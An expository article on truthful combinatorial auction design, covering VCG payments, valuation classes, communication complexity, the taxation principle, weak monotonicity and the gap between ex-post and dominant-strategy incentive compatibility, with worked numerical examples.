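# Truthful auction rules: ex-post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility

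## Combinatorial auctions, valuations and communication

An auction rule is truthful if no bidder can gain by misreporting what the goods are worth to them. When bidders exchange messages over several rounds, this guarantee has a weaker and a stronger form. Ex-post incentive compatibility means that a bidder can't do better than being honest as long as the others act as honest bidders with some set of values would, while dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means this holds whatever the others do. Much of the work on the difference concerns combinatorial auctions, in which a seller offers many different items at once and bidders care which items they get together. Airport slots are a standard example. An airline needs a take-off slot at one airport and a landing slot at another, but a second take-off slot at almost the same time adds little value (Roughgarden, *Lectures on Combinatorial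 Auctions*, 2008). Radio spectrum is the other familiar example, and dozens of government spectrum auctions have raised hundreds of billions of dollars (Roughgarden, *Lower Bounds in Algorithmic Game Theory*, 2015).

### Items, bidders and welfare

There are m items and n bidders. A bundle is any set of items, including the empty set. Each bidder i has a valuation $v_i$, known only to that bidder, that assigns a monetary value $v_i(S)$ to every bundle S. The empty bundle is worth 0, and adding items never lowers a bundle's value. A bidder i who receives S and pays p has utility $v_i(S) - p$ and tries to maximize it. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, point out that this formula assumes that utility changes one for one with money and that a bidder does not care who gets the remaining items.

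An allocation assigns each bidder $i$ a bundle $S_i$ so that no item goes to two bidders. Its welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for their bundles, $\sum_i v_i(S_i)$. Payments don't affect welfare because they only move money from bidders to the seller. The goal throughout is high welfare rather than high revenue.

*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes two separate problems that private valuations create. The auctioneer has to learn enough about the valuations to find a good allocation, and bidders may understate or overstate their valuations when reporting them. Both problems are easy to solve when there is only one item.

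### The second-price auction

In the auction that William Vickrey proposed in 1961, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Say Ann values a painting at 10, Bob at 7 and Carol at 4, and all three bid their values. Ann wins, pays 7 and has utility 3.

Ann cannot gain by changing her bid. Any bid above 7 still wins the painting at a price of 7, because her own bid doesn't affect the price she pays, and any bid below 7 loses the painting and leaves her with 0. Bob gets 0 by bidding honestly. To win, he would have to bid above 10 and pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the others chose their bids, so bidding one's value is a best reply to every possible set of rival bids. Roughgarden adds that, conversely, every dishonest bid does strictly worse than an honest one against some set of rival bids. For example,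 if Ann bids 8 and Bob bids 9, she loses a painting she could have bought for 9.

Truthful bidding depends on the payment rule. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan considers two more obvious rules. If the winner pays nothing, everybody exaggerates their value. If the winner pays their own bid, Ann gains nothing by honestly bidding her value of 10. She would rather bid just above 7, the highest competing bid, but she has to guess what that bid is.

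### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to any number of items. Every bidder reports a whole valuation. The auctioneer picks the allocation A with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays for the damage their presence does to the others:

$$p_i = \max_{B} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(B_j) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(A_j).$$

The first term is the most the other bidders could get if i did not take part, and the second is what they get when i does.

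Take two items, a and b, and two bidders with these values:

| | a alone | b alone | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Bob | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Welfare is 8 if Ann gets both items, 6 if Bob gets both, and 7 if Ann gets a and Bob gets b. The best allocation gives b to Ann and a to Bob, for a welfare of 10. Without Ann, Bob would get both items, worth 6 to him; with her, he gets a value of 5, so Ann pays 1. Without Bob, Ann would get both items, worth 8 to her; with him, she gets a value of 5, so Bob pays 3. Ann's utility is 5 − 1 = 4 and Bob's is 5 − 3 = 2.

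Ann prefers a to b, and she can get a by lying. If she reports 12 for a and 12 for the pair, the auctioneer gives her a and leaves b to Bob. Bob then gets a value of 1 when he could have had 6, so Ann pays 5 and her utility falls from 4 to 1. If she exaggerates enough to win both items, she pays 6 for a pair worth 8 to her, which leaves her a utility of 2. Bob cannot lower his price by lying either. If he reports only 2 for a and 2 for the pair, Ann wins both items and his utility is 0.

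The general proof starts by substituting the payment into Ann's utility, which gives her true value for her bundle, plus the others' reported values for theirs, minus a term that her report cannot affect. Her report therefore affects her utility only through the allocation the auctioneer picks. If she reports honestly, the auctioneer picks the allocation that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so she cannot gain by lying. Nisan also shows that with these payments no bidder receives money and no honest bidder ends up with negative utility. With one item, the formula reduces to the second-price auction.

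The truthfulness guarantee does not cover bidders who collude or a bidder who uses more than one identity. Lehmann and colleagues discuss how a bidder can sometimes pay less in a VCG auction by splitting a bid between two false names.

### Classes of valuations

How hard it is to find a good allocation depends on what valuations the bidders might have. A valuation class is the set of valuations the auctioneer assumes bidders could have. The main distinction is between substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complements, which are worth more. The classes below recur throughout the field. Where an example is three numbers, they are the values of any one item, any two items and all three items.

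| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | 2, 4, 6 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising some prices never makes the bidder drop an item whose own price stayed put | 3, 5, 6 |
| Submodular | An item adds less, or no more, the more the bidder already has | Items worth 2, 2 and 4, with every bundle capped at 4 |
| XOS | The value is the highest total among several additive price lists | 2, 2, 3 |
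| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values | 2, 3, 5 |
| Single-minded | A fixed value for any bundle containing one particular set, otherwise 0 | 10 for any bundle that contains both a and b |
| General monotone | Extra items never lower the value | Steak and wine: 10 each, 40 together |

Lehmann and colleagues proved that the classes without complements form a chain:

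additive ⊂ gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive ⊂ general monotone.

Each containment is strict, and the examples in the rows from submodular to subadditive are the ones they use to show this. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, a bidder with the capped valuation buys the first two items, worth 4 together, for 1. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the bidder switches to the third item alone, dropping the second although its price has not changed. This valuation is therefore submodular but not gross substitutes.

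The values 2, 2, 3 are not submodular, because the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1. They are XOS, though. Three of the price lists put 2 on a single item and 0 on the rest, a fourth puts 1 on every item, and the best list for each bundle gives the right number. (The name abbreviates "XOR of ORs of singletons", after the bidding language that expresses such lists.)

Values of 2 for any one item, 3 for any two and 5 for all three satisfy the subadditive condition, but no collection of price lists can produce them. Some list would have to total 5 across the three items, so its two largest entries would total at least 10/3, which exceeds the 3 that two items are worth. These values also hide a complement, because a bidder who already holds one item gains 1 from either of the others alone but 3 from the two together. Lehmann and colleagues show that submodular valuations are exactly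 the ones in which no such complement appears, whatever the bidder already holds.

A single-minded valuation falls outside the chain unless the bidder wants just one item, in which case it is additive. A bidder who wants a and b together might value each alone at 0 and the pair at 10, which violates subadditivity. Some impossibility proofs in this area therefore use a mixed class. Ron and colleagues, for example, study the class of all valuations that are either subadditive or single-minded.

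Measured by volume, gross substitutes is by far the smallest of the non-additive classes. When each valuation is treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per non-empty bundle, the submodular valuations have positive volume, while the gross substitutes valuations have volume zero once there are three or more items. Gross substitutes valuations get so much attention because they are easy to handle. Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that with such bidders there are always prices on the individual items at which every bidder can have a favourite bundle without any item going to two bidders. Such an allocation maximises welfare.

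### Why bidders cannot just send their valuations

In the VCG auction, every bidder first reports a valuation, which is impractical for most classes of valuations. A set of m items has $2^m - 1$ non-empty bundles, and a valuation may need a separate number for each. Such a valuation takes 1,023 numbers for ten items, over a billion for thirty, and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

Some bidders can describe their valuations in a short message. An additive bidder sends m numbers, and a single-minded bidder names one set and one value. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, call a valuation succinct if polynomially many bits are enough to describe it fully, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of m. This field usually treats polynomial communication as feasible and exponential communication,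 such as $2^m$ bits, as infeasible. XOS and subadditive valuations are not succinct in general.

An auction does not have to collect whole valuations, however. *Communication Complexity of Auctions* (Lahaie and Dixit, 2008) contrasts sealed-bid auctions, which need every bidder's full valuation, with auctions in rounds, which can often reach the best allocation before any bidder has revealed everything. The clearest success is with gross substitutes valuations, for which Nisan and Segal showed that polynomial communication is enough to maximise welfare exactly, so the auctioneer can run VCG with a feasible amount of communication. For submodular, XOS, subadditive and general valuations, exact maximisation takes exponential communication, however the rounds are arranged. This lower bound covers every possible communication protocol, so it requires a definition of a protocol.

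### Protocols and counting bits

*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) describes a protocol as a tree. Play starts at the root. At each node, every bidder writes a message on a blackboard that all can read, and the messages together determine which branch to follow. This repeats until play reaches a leaf, which fixes the allocation and, in an auction with payments, what each bidder pays. A strategy lists what a bidder would write at every node. Since each node corresponds to exactly one history of messages, a strategy can respond to anything the others have written so far. A mechanism is a protocol with payments, together with a prescribed strategy for each valuation a bidder might have. A protocol is simultaneous if it has only one round, so that every bidder writes just once.

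An auction rule, by contrast, is only the function from all the bidders' valuations to an allocation and payments. Different protocols can carry out the same rule. Suppose three bidders have whole-number values from 0 to 15 for one item. The sealed second-price auction is a simultaneous protocol that uses 12 bits, 4 for each bid. The auctioneer could instead call out prices 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each bidder writing one bit per price, "in" or "out", until fewer than two are in. The winner pays the last price at which two bidders were in. If Ann's value is 10, Bob's is 7 and Carol's is 4, Carol goes out at 5, Bob goes out at 8, and Ann pays 7, as in the sealed auction. This takes 8 rounds and 24 bits. Other values could take 15 rounds and 45 bits.

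A protocol's communication is the length of its longest possible transcript, which is 45 bits for the rising-price version here. The communication complexity of a task is the least communication used by any protocol that accomplishes it. The measure comes from Yao's 1979 model, in which two parties each hold part of the input and want to compute an answer from both parts; *Social Surplus Maximization in Sponsored Search Auctions Requires Communication* (2023) gives a compact statement. Computing time does not count, so a lower bound on communication holds however fast the bidders' computers are. Authors also assume that each single value fits into a modest number of bits, since otherwise one enormous number could make any protocol's transcript very long.

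With one item, the sealed auction required less communication than the interactive one. With many items, the reverse can be true, because a sealed report may have to cover every bundle, while an interactive auction can cover only the few that matter.

### Settling for part of the welfare

When the best allocation is too hard to find, the auctioneer can aim for a guaranteed share of its welfare. The approximation ratio measures that share in the worst case. Some authors write the ratio as a factor above 1 and others as a fraction below 1, so a rule that always gets at least half of the best welfare may be called a 2-approximation or a 1/2-approximation.

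The crudest method is to sell all the items as one lot to whoever values the lot most. Each bidder reports only one number. With n bidders, some bidder accounts for at least 1/n of the welfare in the best allocation, and that bidder values the whole lot at least as highly. The method therefore guarantees at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, which is a ratio of n when written as a factor. In the example with Ann and Bob, Ann would get both items, and welfare would be 8 out of a possible 10.

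For general valuations and a small number of bidders, no protocol with a feasible amount of communication achieves a ratio better than n. Roughgarden presents Nisan's proof, which uses a list of t ways to split the m items among the n bidders, chosen so that each bidder's share in any split overlaps every other bidder's share in any different split. Random splits have this property with positive probability even when t is exponential in $m/n^2$. Each bidder privately holds a selection of splits from the list, and values a bundle at 1 if it contains their own share in a selected split and at 0 otherwise. If one split appears in every bidder's selection, using it gives welfare n. If no two selections have a split in common, the overlaps mean that at most one bidder can be satisfied, so welfare is at most 1. Any protocol with a ratio better than n must distinguish these two cases, which takes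 on the order of t/n bits. This number is exponential when m is well above $n^2$.

Structure in the valuations helps a great deal. The table gives ratios, written as factors above 1, for protocols with polynomial communication. The ratios come from *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* (Qiu and colleagues, Qiu and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers deterministic rules, which use no randomness.

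| Class | Best possible if bidders follow the protocol | Best known truthful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | between about 1.23 and 1.58 | order of $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ |
| XOS | about 1.58 | order of $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ |
| Subadditive | 2 | order of $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ |
| General monotone | order of $\sqrt{m}$ (or n, if smaller) | order of $m/\log m$ |

Adding VCG payments to a good approximate protocol does not generally close the gap between the columns, because the argument for VCG assumes that the auctioneer maximises the total reported value, and an approximate protocol does not. Roughgarden shows the problem with a greedy method for single-minded bidders that ranks each bid by its value divided by the square root of the number of items requested. If one bidder wants all of 100 items at a value of 10.1, and 100 others each want a different item at a value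 of 1, the large bid scores 1.01 and each small bid scores 1, so the large bidder wins everything. Without that bidder, the greedy method would have served all the others, for a welfare of 100. The VCG formula therefore charges the winner 100 for a bundle worth 10.1 to them, and they would have done better to bid nothing.

Truthful rules for the four classes below the first row therefore need a different design. The best known rules fall short of what cooperative bidders could achieve by a factor of nearly $\sqrt{m}$. Researchers have proved that some gap must exist, but only in restricted settings, such as auctions with two XOS bidders.

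## What makes an auction rule truthful for a class of valuations

Whether an auction rule is truthful depends on which valuations the bidders might have. To state the condition, take a bidder i with true valuation $v_i$, and write $v_{-i}$ for the valuations that the other bidders report. Say that i receives the bundle S and pays p after reporting $v_i$, but receives S′ and pays p′ after reporting some other valuation $v_i'$. In the definition that Ron and colleagues use, the rule is truthful if every bidder i satisfies

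$$v_i(S) - p \;\ge\; v_i(S') - p'.$$

The left side is i's utility from an honest report, and the right side is i's utility from reporting $v_i'$ instead. Both sides use the true valuation $v_i$ to measure what the bundle is worth. The inequality must hold for every true valuation $v_i$, false report $v_i'$ and combination of the others' reports $v_{-i}$ drawn from the valuation class. The others don't have to be honest, since the formula doesn't include their true valuations.

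### Adding and removing valuations

Suppose Ann's value for a single item is either 0 or 10, and she should win only if it is 10. She pays p if she wins and nothing if she loses. If her value is 10, she must not prefer losing, so p can be at most 10. If her value is 0, she must not gain by reporting 10, so p must be at least 0. Any price from 0 to 10 makes the rule truthful.

If the class also includes a value of 7, and Ann must lose when she has it, the price p must be at least 7. Otherwise she could report 10 and gain 7 − p. A price of 3, which was truthful for the smaller class, is therefore no longer truthful. If the class also included a value of 12 at which Ann must lose, no price would work. The price would have to be at least 12 to deter her from reporting 10 when her value is 12, but when her value is 10 she would rather lose than pay more than 10.

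If Ann's value can be any number from 0 to 10 and she wins only above 7, the price must be exactly 7. At a price of 8, for example, she would rather lose if her value were 7.5. Nisan proves more generally that if a class of valuations is connected, meaning that small changes can lead from any valuation to any other without leaving the class, the allocation determines each bidder's payments up to an amount that depends only on the others' reports. In classes with gaps, such as whole-number values, the allocation determines payments less precisely.

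Each valuation added to a class adds inequalities that a truthful rule must satisfy. A bidder with that valuation must not gain by lying, bidders with other valuations must not gain by reporting it, and truthful reporting must remain optimal for everyone else when a rival reports it. Removing valuations only removes inequalities, so a truthful rule stays truthful on every smaller class. For example, VCG is truthful for general monotone valuations and therefore for submodular ones.

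When the class of valuations is large enough, very few rules are truthful. Nisan presents a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 for bidders who may assign any value to each outcome, even when outcomes differ only in what other people receive. If there are at least three outcomes and each of them can occur, the only truthful rules are variants of VCG that give weights to bidders and bonuses to outcomes. Bidders in a combinatorial auction care only about their own bundle, so truthfulness imposes fewer inequalities and other rules can satisfy them. Ron and colleagues mention that some of these rules are bizarre and that a full classification may not be feasible.

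### Menus and the taxation principle

If the other bidders' reports are fixed and two different reports would each win Ann the bundle S, a truthful rule must charge her the same price for both. Suppose one report led to a price of 9 and the other to a price of 6. If the first report were the honest one, Ann could send the second instead, receive the same bundle and save 3. Her price can therefore depend on the bundle she wins and on the others' reports, but not otherwise on her own report. This is the taxation principle, which goes back to work by Peter Hammond and Roger Guesnerie around 1980.

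The other bidders' valuations thus determine the menu each bidder faces, which lists a price for every bundle. In *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, Dobzinski (2018) sets an infinite price for bundles that no report could win. Ann must also receive a bundle that gives her the highest utility at the menu's prices. If another available bundle were better for her, she would gain by sending a report that wins it. Nisan shows that these two properties are sufficient as well as necessary. When both hold, a lie can only exchange Ann's best bundle for another one from the same menu.

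In the VCG example with Ann and Bob, Bob valued a at 5, b at 1 and the pair at 6. With two bidders, Ann's price for a bundle is the value Bob loses when he can't have those items.

| Bundle | Ann's price | Ann's value | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 | 1 |
| b | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 | 4 |
| both | 6 − 0 = 6 | 8 | 2 |

If Ann reports truthfully, she gets b for 1. Her two lies in that example left her with utilities of 1 and 2 because she got the other two bundles in the table instead. Ann's valuation sets Bob's prices at 3 for a, 2 for b and 8 for the pair, and his best choice is a. Both can have their favourite bundles because the bundles don't overlap. Much of the difficulty in designing truthful rules is giving each bidder a favourite bundle from a menu that the others determine, without giving any item to two bidders.

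Dobzinski also shows that one can assume a menu never charges less for a bundle than for a smaller bundle it contains. If it did, no bidder would choose the smaller bundle, because extra items never lower a bidder's value. Lowering the smaller bundle's price to match the larger one's therefore doesn't change the outcome, as long as ties go to the larger bundle.

### Bidders who want a single bundle

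Menus are simplest for a single-minded bidder whose desired bundle the auctioneer already knows. The bidder's only private information is one number, the value of the bundle. This case arises, for instance, when a message has to travel over a particular set of network links. Mu'alem and Nisan (2002) study it in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*.

If losers pay nothing, only the price of the desired bundle matters. The bidder should win when their value is above that price and lose when it is below. The rule must therefore be monotone, meaning that a bidder who wins with one reported value would also win with any higher one. A winner must pay the critical value, which separates losing reports from winning ones. Mu'alem and Nisan prove that a rule under which losers pay nothing is truthful exactly when it meets these two conditions.

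Critical-value payments fix the greedy method that failed with VCG payments. That method ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the number of items, so raising a bid never moves it down the ranking. In the earlier example, where a bid of 10.1 for all 100 items beat 100 bids of 1 for single items, the VCG formula charged the winner 100. The critical value is 10, because a bid of 10 for 100 items scores 1, the same as each small bid. The winner therefore pays 10 and has a utility of 0.1. A small bidder could outrank the large bid only by reporting more than 1.01, and would then pay 1.01 for an item worth 1.

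Combining two monotone rules can produce a rule that is not monotone. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol compete for one item, which Bob values at 1 and Carol at 15. Under the first rule, Bob wins if Ann bids below 10, Carol wins if Ann bids at least 10 but less than 20, and Ann wins if she bids 20 or more. Under the second, Ann wins if she bids at least 8, and Bob wins otherwise. Both rules are monotone for every bidder. The auctioneer runs both and uses whichever result has higher welfare. If Ann bids 9, the first rule gives the item to Bob, for a welfare of 1, and the second gives it to Ann, for a welfare of 9, so Ann wins. If she bids 12, the first rule gives it to Carol, for a welfare of 15, and the second gives it to Ann, for a welfare of 12, so Ann loses. If her true value is 12, she would do better to report 9.

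Mu'alem and Nisan identify a property, bitonicity, that prevents this. It requires that welfare not increase as a losing bid rises and not decrease as a winning bid rises. The first of the two rules violates it, since welfare jumps from 1 to 15 when Ann's losing bid reaches 10. Taking the better of two bitonic monotone rules always gives a monotone rule.

The bundle may also be private, as in Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. This enlarges the class of valuations, because a bidder can now misreport the bundle as well as its value. Suppose a winner receives exactly the bundle they asked for. A bidder who leaves out an item they need gets no value from winning, but one who asks for extra items still gets the full value, and could gain if the larger request had a lower critical value. The critical value must therefore never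 fall when a bidder adds items to the request.

Suppose an auctioneer ranks bids by value multiplied by the number of items requested. This ranking is monotone in value, so critical-value payments make the auction truthful when bundles are known, but bidders may gain by misreporting their bundles when they are not. Ann wants only item a, which is worth 6 to her, and Bob bids 10 for the same item. Ann's honest bid scores 6 and loses. If she bids 6 for a and b together, her score is 12 and she wins. She pays the critical value of 5, so she gains 1 by lying. Dividing value by the square root of the number of items avoids this problem because asking for extra items lowers a bid's score. Mu'alem and Nisan note that their results need the auctioneer to verify only how many items a bidder wants, which would be enough to detect Ann's lie.

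### Richer classes

A bidder with, say, a submodular valuation might win any of many bundles, so the condition has to compare bundles. Fix the other reports again, and suppose Ann gets S if she reports v and S′ if she reports v′. In a truthful rule,

$$v'(S') - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S') - v(S).$$

If changing her report moves Ann from S to S′, her reported value for S′ minus her reported value for S must be at least as large in the new report as in the old one. Nisan calls this condition weak monotonicity. *Incentive Compatibility in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen, 2003) calls it "non-decreasing in marginal utilities".

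Truthfulness requires weak monotonicity. A bidder with valuation v who receives S must not want to switch to S′, so the extra price of S′ is at least $v(S') - v(S)$. A bidder with valuation v′ who receives S′ must not want to switch to S, so the same extra price is at most $v'(S') - v'(S)$. Both can hold only if $v'(S') - v'(S) \ge v(S') - v(S)$. When S is the empty bundle and S′ is the one bundle that a single-minded bidder wants, this is ordinary monotonicity.

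Weak monotonicity does not always guarantee that suitable prices exist. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two identical units and a buyer who has one of three valuations.

| Valuation | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Units the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 2 |

Every pair meets the condition. One unit is worth more under B than under A, the second unit is worth 35 under C and 25 under B, and two units are worth more under C than under A. If a buyer who receives nothing pays 0, one unit must cost at least 55, or a buyer with valuation A would report B. The second unit must add at least 25, or a buyer with valuation B would report C. Two units therefore cost at least 80, but they are worth only 75 to a buyer with valuation C, who would report A instead.

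The exact condition must cover longer cycles of lies like this one. Jean-Charles Rochet found it in 1987, and *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, 2021) restates it. Suppose any number of valuations are arranged in a circle, and each is assigned its value for the bundle it wins minus its value for the bundle the next valuation wins. Truthful prices exist exactly when no such circle has a negative sum. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives −55 − 25 + 75 = −5, which is the amount by which the price of 80 exceeds C's value of 75.

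For many classes, it is enough to check pairs rather than every circle. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that weak monotonicity suffices if the number of outcomes is finite and the class is convex, meaning that any mixture of two valuations in the class is also in the class. The submodular, XOS, subadditive and general monotone classes are all convex, but a class that consists only of A, B and C is not. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that weak monotonicity still doesn't suffice when all the mixtures of any two of these valuations are added. But any extension of the allocation to a full convex class must violate weak monotonicity for some pair.

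Gross substitutes valuations do not form a convex class, and for some time it was an open question whether checking pairs of these valuations is enough to show that a rule is truthful. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy proved that it is enough for deterministic rules.

### Procedures that work only for some classes

A procedure that is truthful for one class of valuations may not be truthful for a larger class. Suppose the other bidders' reports have fixed Ann's prices, and the auctioneer looks for her best bundle by local search. Starting with no items, the auctioneer repeatedly adds, drops or swaps a single item, always choosing the change that raises her reported utility most, and stops when no such change raises it. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti proved in 1999 that if Ann's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, a bundle that no such change can improve is the best bundle overall, so she has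 no reason to lie.

Suppose Ann now has the valuation from the earlier example, which is submodular but not gross substitutes. She values x and y at 2 each and z at 4, with every bundle capped at 4. The prices are 1 for x, 1 for y and 2.5 for z. The search first adds z, which gives her a utility of 1.5. Adding x or y would then lower her utility to 0.5, swapping z for either of them would lower it to 1, and dropping z would lower it to 0. The search therefore stops, although x and y together would give her a utility of 2. If Ann instead reports that x and y are worth 2 each and z is worth nothing, the search finds that pair. This false report is a gross substitutes valuation, so bidders in the smaller class could make it too, but none of them could gain from it.

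Dobzinski's general explanation is that procedures relying on gross substitutes can find a bidder's best bundle without learning the whole menu. In a richer class of valuations, bidders have more ways to deviate, so a procedure that takes this shortcut may no longer be truthful.

The same problem can occur in classes larger than gross substitutes. In the extended parallel second-price auction, which Qiu describes, two bidders each state a value for each individual item. The higher bidder on an item gets the right to buy it at the lower bidder's stated value, and each bidder then buys their favorite set of the items they have rights to. This is truthful for subadditive valuations because an honest bidder is outbid only on items that would cost at least what each is worth to them on its own, and adding such items to a bundle never raises its value by more than their total price.

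The argument fails when the rights are complements. Suppose rights a and b are worth 0 separately and 10 together to Ann, and Bob states 2 for each. Ann wins neither if she states her values honestly, but by stating 3 for each she can buy both for 4 and gain 6.

Even subadditive bidders can have an incentive to exaggerate if they already hold an item. With the earlier values of 2, 3 and 5 for one, two and three items, a bidder who holds one item gains 1 from either other item but 3 from both. If the rival states 1.2 for each, an honest bidder again wins no rights, but one who exaggerates buys both for 2.4 and gains 0.6. Qiu wants to hand out some items at random before auctioning the rest, so he has to restrict the bidders to submodular valuations.

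### Rules that are truthful for every valuation

Dobzinski observes that the vast majority of known truthful mechanisms are truthful for general valuations, and that authors typically use the restriction to a narrower class only to prove how much welfare the mechanism achieves.

Maximal-in-range rules are one large family of truthful rules. The auctioneer fixes a list of allowed allocations before seeing any reports, picks the one with the highest reported welfare and charges VCG payments computed over the same list. The VCG proof applies unchanged because the auctioneer maximises exactly over the list. One example is selling all the items as one lot in a second-price auction. With n bidders, the list contains n allocations, each giving everything to a different bidder. The valuation class affects only how the welfare of the best allocation on the list compares with the highest welfare any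 allocation could achieve.

Posted-price rules are the other main family. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) uses a sequential version, in which the seller fixes a price for each item and buyers arrive one at a time, each taking their favourite bundle from what is left. In a buyer's menu, the price of each bundle is the sum of its item prices, with an infinite price on any item already sold. The buyer's report cannot change this menu, so reporting truthfully is best whatever their valuation.

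Rubinstein and Singla use the XOS condition to calculate welfare. With an XOS valuation, a single price list gives the value of a buyer's bundle in the best allocation, so that value splits into one contribution per item, and any part of the bundle is worth at least the sum of its items' contributions. Suppose for simplicity that the seller knows these contributions and prices each item at half of its own. Each sold item brings in half its contribution as revenue. Each buyer could have bought the unsold items from their bundle in the best allocation and kept at least the other half of those items' contributions as utility, so their actual choice must have been at least as good. Revenue and utility therefore add up to at least half of the best possible welfare.

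In practice the seller doesn't know the contributions. Rubinstein and Singla assume that each buyer's valuation comes from an unknown probability distribution, and their mechanism learns suitable prices from sample valuations. For XOS buyers, it gets arbitrarily close to half of the best expected welfare. For any fixed accuracy, the number of samples it needs grows only like log log m.

When buyers have complements, the mechanism loses its welfare guarantee but stays truthful. Suppose items a and b are priced at 0.5 each. The first buyer values a at 1 and buys it. The second buyer values the pair at 100 and either item alone at 0, so she buys nothing once a is gone. Welfare is 1 instead of the possible 100, but neither buyer could have gained by lying.

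## How ex-post and dominant-strategy guarantees come apart

Truthfulness compares reporting the true valuation with reporting another, so a bidder can cheat only by misreporting. In a protocol with several rounds, bidders can read the others' messages before choosing their next one, and their messages need not fit any single valuation. A guarantee that bidders can't gain by cheating must therefore specify which behaviour by the other bidders it covers.

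### The two definitions

Write $s_i(v_i)$ for the honest strategy, the one that the mechanism prescribes to bidder i with valuation $v_i$. Let $u_i(v_i;\, t_i, t_{-i})$ be the utility of a bidder whose true valuation is $v_i$ and who plays the strategy $t_i$ while the others play $t_{-i}$. The mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible if every bidder i satisfies

$$u_i(v_i;\, s_i(v_i),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i;\, t_i,\, s_{-i}(v_{-i}))$$

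for all valuations $v_i$ and $v_{-i}$ in the class and every strategy $t_i$. It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if every bidder i satisfies

$$u_i(v_i;\, s_i(v_i),\, t_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i;\, t_i,\, t_{-i})$$

for every valuation $v_i$ in the class, every strategy $t_i$ and every combination of strategies $t_{-i}$.

Both definitions let bidder i deviate in any way the protocol allows, and both measure the result by i's true valuation. They differ only in what the other bidders may do. The ex-post condition covers only cases where the others play honestly for some valuations in the class, while dominance covers, in Qiu's words, "all strategy profiles, not merely all profiles of prescribed strategies".

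A bidder with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know anything about the other bidders. Under the ex-post guarantee, a bidder doesn't need to know the others' valuations but must trust that they are following the prescribed strategies. If they are, no bidder regrets having been honest, even after learning everyone's valuation. The ex-post guarantee goes back to a 1985 paper by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean.

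Dominance implies the ex-post condition because the honest strategies $s_{-i}(v_{-i})$ are among the strategies $t_{-i}$ that dominance covers. The converse can fail even in an auction with one item and two bidders.

### Second-price bids made in turn

Honest bidding in a second-price auction is the textbook example of a dominant strategy, but whether it is dominant depends on how the auctioneer collects the bids, as Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) point out in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*. Suppose Ann bids first, and Bob sees her bid before making his own. The higher bidder still wins and pays the other's bid. Ann values the item at 10, and Bob's strategy is to bid 9 if she bids 10 and to bid 0 otherwise. If Ann bids honestly, she wins the item for 9 and earns 1. If she bids 11, she wins it for nothing and earns 10, so honest bidding is not a dominant strategy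 for her.

Honest bidding by both is still an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by deviating while the other bids honestly. If Bob is honest, he bids his value whatever Ann does, so she faces a fixed price, as in the sealed auction. Ann's bid is already final when Bob bids, so honesty is dominant for him. It is not dominant for Ann, because Bob can react to what she does.

| Bob's strategy | Ann's utility if she bids 10 | Ann's utility if she bids 11 |
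|---|---|---|
| Always bid 0 (honest if his value is 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Always bid 9 (honest if his value is 9) | 1 | 1 |
| Bid 9 if Ann bids 10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 |

If Bob bids honestly, Ann does equally well with either bid. The contingent strategy makes honest bidding worse for her because Bob bids 9 after one of her bids and 0 after the other. No single value would lead an honest Bob to do this, since he would bid his value, whether 9 or 0, after either of her bids.

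Ann has no dominant strategy at all. Whatever bid x she chooses, Bob might have planned to bid 9 on seeing x and 0 on seeing anything else, in which case any other positive bid would have served her better. Contingent strategies can also reward bidding below one's value. In Dobzinski's version of the example, the second bidder bids 0.99 if the first bids 1, and bids 1 otherwise. With a value of 10, Ann would earn 9 by bidding honestly and 9.01 by bidding 1.

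Bob gains nothing by playing like this. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) calls such strategies "bizarre", but a dominant strategy must still be a best reply to them.

### Protecting an honest bidder from reactions

Honesty can be a dominant strategy even when bidders bid in rounds and see one another's messages, as in the rising-price auction, where they write "in" or "out" at each price. While the price is below Ann's value, leaving earns her nothing (ties aside), and staying can't cost her money because she can still leave later. Bob can respond to her staying by pushing up the price, but he can't reward her for leaving.

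Qiu describes two ways a mechanism can protect a bidder from contingent strategies. The honest message may guarantee a good enough outcome however the others react, as staying in does here. Or the others may have to commit before they see the message, as they do when bids are sealed.

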